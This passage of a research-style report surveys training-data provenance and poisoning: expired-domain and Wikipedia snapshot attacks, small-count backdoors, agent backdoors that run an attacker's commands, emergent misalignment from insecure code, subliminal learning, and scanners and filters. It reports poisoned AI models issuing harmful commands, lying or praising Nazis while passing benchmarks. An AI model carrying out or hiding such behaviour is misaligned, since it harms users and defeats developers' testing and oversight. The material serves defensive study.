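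The figure of 1.1 million is also hard to interpret. Amazon deliberately used a loose matching threshold and says that a high percentage of the matches were false. Without that percentage and the number of files Amazon scanned, nobody can work out how common the material was. The reporting form added to the confusion because it had a single box for "Generative AI". For months, journalists and politicians believed that the reports described large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn notes that, according to Amazon, none of the reports described such images.

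### Missing and wrong records

Poor records are common even for well-known public datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. It concentrated on licences, the terms on which an owner lets others use the data. A dataset without a licence isn't necessarily dangerous, but a licence is one of the few facts about origin that people have a legal reason to record. If it is missing or wrong, other facts may well be too.

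| Site listing the datasets | No licence given | Terms shown as too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The two columns overlap because the second also counts datasets whose owners had restricted their use but for which the site gave no licence. By searching papers and original web pages, the team reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 30%. Much of the information therefore existed but had been lost as people copied and repackaged the data. People often mistakenly gave a dataset the licence of the code that came with it. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers by hand to find where the text had originally come from.

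More recent audits suggest that the problem continues when people build models from the data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled as allowing almost unrestricted use lacked the licence text needed to support that label. Among models trained on properly documented datasets, only about 28% kept the dataset's copyright notice. These results cover only models whose developers name their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of models on Hugging Face meet this condition, and that record-keeping for these models may be better or worse than for the rest.

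### Web pages that change after collection

In a dataset made of links, the content behind a link can also change after someone has checked it. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can take it over and send any image they like to people who download the dataset later, while the old caption stays in place. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an older collection of about 400 million images, this way for $60. That is roughly 40,000 images, far more than some poisoning attacks need.

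To find out whether anyone still downloaded these old lists of links, the team bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent no images to anyone. New datasets are also vulnerable. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains expired in the meantime, so an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images on the day it came out.

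Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks and found none. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed within months of the dataset's release, but in a sample of a few thousand domains, no change looked malicious. In another dataset, one new domain owner was replacing images with advertisements. This is good evidence that nobody was attacking these datasets on a large scale in 2022, but much weaker evidence against small attacks, because the sample was small compared with the more than four million domains that had at least one changed image.

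Datasets that store copies instead of links can preserve false text that was online only briefly. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits a page just before the software copies it can get false text into the permanent copy. The paper suggests copying the articles in random order, or waiting long enough for trusted editors to correct them.

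### Attempts to influence what models learn

Some people try to influence AI systems through the web. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages but have few human readers. In 2025, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the network's real target might be the crawlers that collect data for AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that year that the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time.

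This result doesn't show that the network had altered anyone's training data. Some of the answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found them by searching the web while answering. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found false claims in only about 5% of answers and concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network when there was little reliable coverage of a subject.

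Anti-AI activists are more open about their aims. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed AI crawlers subtly faulty computer code. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures so that a model learns the wrong associations from them. Nightshade has worked in its makers' experiments, but we don't know from these whether it has affected any commercial model. A developer may filter out the altered material or never use it. To prove an effect, someone would have to compare models trained with and without the material, or find a behaviour that a model could hardly have learned anywhere else.

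### Looking for 250 documents among 260 million

Suppose an attacker gets 250 harmful documents into a training set of 260 million, about as many as experimenters have needed to install a simple backdoor. An auditor who picks a document at random has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of picking a harmful one. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one document a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, that would take 26 years.

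Auditors also have to recognise a harmful document when they read it. If they spot only one in ten, they need to read about 31 million documents. They may spot fewer than one in ten when the harmful document is a page of ordinary text with one odd phrase in it.

Software can scan all 260 million documents, but someone has to specify what to look for. The confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B were almost six times rarer than the documents in this example, but Thiel could find them because databases of such images already existed. No such database exists for a trigger phrase that an attacker has just invented. A program could list phrases that appear suspiciously often, but the web contains a lot of innocent repetition, such as menus and legal notices, so people would still have to sort through a very long list.

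### What records, hashes and signatures can establish

A good provenance record helps most after someone has found a problem. If a harmful document turns up, the developer can use the record to look for others from the same source and work out which models were trained on them. But the record is only as reliable as the people who wrote it, and a document from a respectable website can still be harmful.

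A matching cryptographic hash shows that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier. If LAION records the hash of an image and an attacker later replaces the image, anyone who checks the hash will notice. But if the attacker's image was already there when LAION computed the hash, it will pass the check. Harmless changes also make an image fail the check. All 175 million altered images in LAION-400M would fail, and a developer would lose more than 40% of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues report that maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied followed their recommendation to use such checks, but several newer datasets were released without them. Hashes can also have unplanned uses. LAION computed its own in 2023 to guard against poisoning, and a year later used them to find the abuse images.

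A digital signature also links the file to a person or organisation. It shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the signer read the file or was honest, or that nobody had stolen the key.

Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and, for data collected from the web, list the top 10% of domains by volume of content. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe the sources of their data, roughly how much there is, and when they collected it. They must also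 state whether it includes personal information and whether they used synthetic data.

An auditor could learn from these summaries that a model was trained mostly on English text or on another model's output. The summaries are much less useful for finding a few harmful documents, which could easily come from the 90% of domains that the EU template leaves out. Neither law requires developers to publish hashes of individual documents, so an outsider who discovers a poisoned web page usually can't check whether a particular model was trained on it.

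## Experiments with deliberately poisoned data

Researchers who write harmful documents themselves can compare a model trained on those documents with one trained without them, which auditors usually can't do. They also know the trigger, so they can test inputs that an ordinary tester would never think to try.

A backdoor is the clearest case of a rare, severe failure placed in data. The model almost never fails this way without the trigger, but can fail almost every time with it. If a trigger that always works appears in one of every ten million uses, the rule of three implies that a developer would need about 30 million tests on real inputs to be fairly sure of seeing the failure. An attacker can cause it in a single use, and can choose when it will do the most harm.

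### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The standard dataset had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and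 trained each version three times, with different random starting points.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger, was easy to measure. The team used perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. If a model gives every token in a text a one-in-20 chance, for example, the perplexity is 20. The team compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

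The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The minimum therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, at least for this behaviour. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

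### Other behaviours, and poisoned fine-tuning data

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

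The team then trained the poisoned model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly but did not disappear. Three versions of the backdoor, all of which initially worked almost every time, faded at different speeds, and the team had too few cases to explain why. In a related run, each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the backdoor's success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

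Clean training also made testers less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off too. Further clean training quickly stopped this, while the real trigger kept working.

In fine-tuning, even fewer poisoned examples were enough. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data meant to make it refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also repeated the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

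For Llama, they summarised the results with a formula, in which n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

According to the formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets. The required number also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. When they varied it, the number needed for GPT-3.5-Turbo ranged from 20 to 90.

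### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour much more severe than producing gibberish in a chat window. They targeted agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the severity of the failure can change after the developer has trained and tested the model.

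The team trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiment, 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on command-line tasks and general conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

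The experiments used two types of trigger. One was ordinary text, a file path containing the name of a particular company. A request from one of the company's employees might well include such a path, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page.

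For each of about 1,000 test requests, the agent made 32 attempts. The researchers counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 outputs contained the harmful command. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. The rate per attempt is much lower:

| Model size | Ordinary text: at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary text: per attempt | Rare string: at least one hit in 32 | Rare string: per attempt |
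|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages of three training runs, which varied a lot. With the ordinary-text trigger, results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. The increase with model size is clear for the ordinary-text trigger but less certain for the rare string.

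The risk also varied between requests. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 4.0% of all attempts succeeded. If every request had carried the same risk, about 73% of requests would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. A minority of requests had a high elicitation probability, and most had a very low one. Someone who tested the trigger on a handful of requests could easily conclude that it did nothing.

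Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning, made the backdoor succeed much more often. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the average success rate was 30% after pretraining, 92% after fine-tuning, and about the same after the two later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the pretrained model not having learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have badly underestimated the risk in the finished agent.

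Poisoned documents that described the harmful rule in ordinary prose worked far better than those that imitated an agent's conversations. With the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate on the largest model was 92.7% for the prose descriptions and 3.2% for the imitated conversations.

### What ordinary tests revealed

Ordinary tests showed almost no sign of these backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When they removed the trigger from the rare-string requests, at most 0.06% of the outputs contained the command. Models trained without poison never issued it.

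A determined tester could detect a rate of 0.06%, since about 5,000 similar tests would give a 95% chance of at least one case. But this was the worst result for any group of models, and the tester would need a grader that recognised the command as dangerous.

Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. After post-training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The poisoned Pythia model also scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight benchmarks that Souly and colleagues tried.

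*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) offers part of an explanation. The researchers corrupted much larger shares of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × s^a, where s is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, cutting the share by a factor of 1,000 would cut the damage by the same factor. They did not measure backdoors, but their result suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents would usually affect a model's general quality too little for anyone to notice, even if they teach it one very specific response.

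### Does the number or the share matter?

If the number of poisoned documents matters, larger datasets offer no protection. If their share matters, an attacker needs more documents as datasets grow.

The first study gives good evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed depends little on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number stayed similar when they varied the dataset fourfold for the two smaller models without changing the model, and when they varied it a hundredfold in fine-tuning. These tests matter because they usually increased the size of the model along with the dataset. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so this might have cancelled out the effect of extra clean data.

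The main experiment by Hu and colleagues can't answer the question, because all three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents and the same amount of clean text. Their smaller tests are more relevant. In one, 0.0005% of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that produced gibberish in the first study. The backdoor barely survived post-training, after which the 4-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests with the rare string.

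The two studies used similar numbers of poisoned tokens but very different numbers of documents. The 500,000 tokens came from 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, while the 420,000 came from 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 of their short documents, the attack failed in all five tests. This is consistent with the earlier result, because those documents contained only about an eighth as many tokens as the 250 in the first study. The behaviour was also harder to plant, and it had to survive three stages of clean post-training.

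Hu and colleagues also put 50,000 poisoned documents into datasets of three sizes. With the rare string, the results after post-training were:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of poison | At least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither rule fits these results. Success varied more than thirtyfold even though the number of documents was the same each time, and it was lowest when the share was highest. But each result comes from a single training run, and runs in the main experiment varied widely, so the differences may be mostly chance.

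Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, still answered ordinary questions in English. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

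The paper's explanation is that every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so these examples don't show which of the two goes with German. In the paper's simple regression model, training on them alone links German mostly to the number task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The clean lists contain number tasks without German, so adding them links German to the name instead.

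Adding correctly labelled data also made the poisoned data more effective in a small image classifier. The researchers trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and wrongly labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. It then mistook 9.8% of the other digits for a 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the error rate rose to 60.5%.

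An attack's success can depend on whether the clean data provides a contrast with the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments always included such a contrast, with as many harmful requests followed by refusals as poisoned requests followed by harmful answers. In a large web dataset, most poisoned documents probably have some clean counterparts, but nobody has measured how much this matters in pretraining.

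The evidence suggests that the success of a simple backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, at least within the range researchers have tested. It is not yet known whether this also holds for complex backdoors.

### What is unknown about the largest models

The largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas frontier models are trained on trillions. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would still plant the gibberish backdoor if success depends only on the number of poisoned documents. If it depends on their share of the training data, an attacker would need about 14,000. Matching the 0.1% share that Hu and colleagues used for their agents would take 15 billion poisoned tokens, or about 75 million short documents.

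An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted web comment has a 0.13% chance of being included.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attacks succeeded more often as model size increased, with no sign of levelling off. The concern is reasonable, but three sizes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters are a weak basis for a forecast about models hundreds of times larger. Many developers also add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and neither team tested its effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that the behaviour models learned from the 250 documents was producing gibberish, not stealing data. Hu and colleagues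 planted one fixed command, so their work doesn't show whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to its situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the agent edits.

### Poison without a trigger

Poisoned data can also change a model's answers to all users. Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to the Pile, a public collection of training text (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine, 2025). When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, the models produced 4.8% more harmful content. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

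This kind of poison has no trigger, so a tester can find it by asking the right questions. The benchmarks missed it because most of their questions are about other topics.

Attackers could also poison the human judgements used in post-training. Developers often train a reward model, which scores another model's answers, on pairs of answers that people have marked as better and worse. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 such pairs, then swapped the labels on a small share of them, chosen because they taught safety most strongly. Reward models trained on the altered data scored substantially lower on a safety benchmark but almost the same on ordinary chat. A model trained to score well with such a reward model could learn unsafe habits from the wrong labels, even if the data contained no unusual text.

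### Poisoned post-training data and altered models

Many companies start from somebody else's model or fine-tuning data, so an attacker doesn't need to tamper with pretraining. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It measures stealth by comparing a backdoored agent's scores on two coding benchmarks with a clean agent's. A stealthy attack by this measure leaves the scores unchanged, so good scores are no evidence that an agent is clean.

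Developers also train agents on records of other agents using live websites. Someone who hides an instruction on one of those sites could make the recorded agent do something harmful, and that record would then become training data.

An attacker with access to a model's files may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. The technique, named Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Even a perfect audit of the training data would miss this backdoor, but the researchers found that frontier agents could spot the unusual edits.

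*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers sign each checkpoint and verify it at every later stage, so that nobody can swap in an altered copy unnoticed. As with signed data files, this does not detect or remove poison that was there before signing.

### Filtering the data

A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 of the longer documents into a dataset and 250 are enough. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250, and the attack still works. To get below 100, the number that was too few in the first study, the filter would have to remove more than 96%.

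False alarms matter less to a developer filtering training data than to an auditor. If a filter wrongly removes 0.1% of 260 million documents, the developer loses 260,000 harmless ones and hardly notices. An auditor trying to prove that someone had poisoned the data would have to read all 260,000. Developers can therefore use strict filters, as long as they don't remove the rare cases a model needs to learn.

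It is hard to know what to filter. The most effective documents in the agent experiment were normally formatted, ordinary prose, and the ordinary-text trigger was a plausible file path. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that planted comments did not make the usual filters rate a page as lower quality. Testing a suspicious dataset separately can also mislead. A developer who trained a model on only the 5,000 number lists from Clarke and colleagues would see no German in its output and might approve the lists, even though mixing them with clean data creates the backdoor.

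Filters can work better when the developer knows which behaviour to protect. When Shi and colleagues removed the training pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety, their reward models scored higher on the safety benchmark.

### Training on clean data

Studies disagree on whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that had the German-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with Pythia its success rate fell almost to zero. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards also reduced the success rate to near zero. But the agent backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, and Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier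 work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

Clean training may have succeeded largely because of the examples chosen. Answering German questions in English directly opposes the planted behaviour, and the researchers knew what that behaviour was, which a real developer usually wouldn't. The clean training in the agent experiment taught useful commands and general safety, but probably little that contradicted the planted rule. Model size may matter too, since Anthropic's backdoors lasted better in larger models. Clean training is worth doing, but a developer can't assume that it has worked.

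### Scanning finished models

A scanner looks for a backdoor in the model itself, without needing the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented one. It relies on models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which can make it reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases from that text and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model focus on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make its output much less varied because it converges on one planted response. The scanner ranks the phrases by the strength of these effects. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, since part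 of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a detector that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%.

Even a low false alarm rate would matter if backdoors are rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would find about 88 of the backdoors and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. That would still narrow the search from 100,000 models to about 1,100.

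The method has other limits. It needs the model's files, according to Microsoft, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The researchers added backdoors to models with up to 14 billion parameters and tested the method on those. A model might memorize poisoned documents less strongly if only a few hundred were mixed in with hundreds of millions of others during pretraining.

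The first step can fail, as it did in a test on a different backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). The trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Methods that need only a model's outputs have done worse so far. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested one that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. It found a trigger in 7.0% of rounds with a backdoored Qwen-3, but in only one of 190 rounds with a backdoored Llama-3.2. It also reported a false trigger in two of 193 rounds with the clean Llama, so for that model a reported trigger was no evidence of a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence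 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes a similar difficulty with methods that try to reconstruct the planted response. The older methods almost never recovered its exact wording, so the evaluators had to accept approximate matches.

### Checking what the model does

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage, which Hu and colleagues regard as the more practical defence for agents. The agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. They can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict what it may do, or require a person to approve risky commands, although someone must decide beforehand which commands count as risky.

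Checking written answers is harder because a false statement can look like a true one. Alber and colleagues compared their models' medical statements with a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but roughly one in five of its warnings was false. It also works only in fields that already have such a database.

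## Experiments on how ordinary-looking data changes behaviour, and attempts to predict it

Training data can also change a model in ways nobody intended. In experiments since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned models on computer code or lists of numbers and found that the models then answered unrelated questions differently, sometimes dangerously. To avoid such changes, a developer has to predict how a dataset will affect a model, which is harder than checking what the dataset contains.

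### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on about 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers. In one example, a user wants a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. The user never asked for the flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team called this emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want.)

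According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the team used secure code, or when the users in the training examples wanted insecure code for educational purposes, so the flaws in the code alone did not cause it.

The rate of bad answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions the original team picked after seeing the results, and 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen beforehand. Even 6% is common enough that about 50 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. But a developer who had trained a model to write code might test only its code and miss these answers.

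Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking the models to complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with someone describing what they would do to a person who had betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote about threatening the person with a gun and shooting them. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

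That apparent size threshold may depend on the training data and the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) got harmful answers from models with 14 to 32 billion parameters after training them on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Rewriting the content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

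Stopping training early can help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most learned the coding task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the coding skill and no detectable misalignment. But a developer must already be testing for misalignment to know when to stop.

Removing obviously bad examples may not be enough either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too.

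### Failures that need a familiar context

Real training data rarely consists entirely of bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to answer in a code template like those in the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22%.

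In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Further training on harmless data could hide the problem without removing it. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples, which had seemed safe in the original study, also misbehaved when questions resembled its training prompts.

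These models behave as if they had a backdoor that nobody planted. Suppose one use in 10,000 contains the right cue, and 22% of those uses go wrong. At ten million uses a day, we would expect about 220 failures a day, but a test of 1,000 typical prompts would have about a 2% chance of catching one. The developer has one advantage over the victim of an attack, because the cues come from the developer's own training data and they can write test questions that resemble each part of it.

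### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect, which they named subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on only the teacher's numbers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

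Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10,000 number lists per dataset. When the teacher was told to love wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. In training, every list came after a standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The effect was fragile, and the rate was only about 13% when the researchers left this instruction out of the test.

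Training one model on another's output can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones, such as a fondness for wolves. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues passed on misalignment this way, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors spread the same way. Developers often train models on text from other models, and a filter for harmful content would find nothing to remove from text that passes on traits like this.

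One explanation involves activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations in much the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

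This may also explain why the effect seemed to need a teacher and student with the same base model. Different models represent cats in different ways, so a shift that means "cats" in one may mean little in another. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had trained on lists from an unbiased model:

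| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is how many percentage points more likely the student became to name the teacher's animal. It was usually small when the teacher and student were different models, but it reached 61 points in one run where their starting weights and data order differed. Using an unrelated teacher therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for large ones.

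Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, this still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in the smallest models.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but not when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues found it with full training, though in a much smaller model. This matters because many companies use LoRA to adapt models cheaply.

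*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a judge model can also pass on a preference without number lists, just by scoring a student model's attempts. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

### Removing dangerous biology from pretraining data

Developers can also change behaviour by removing data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored about half. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

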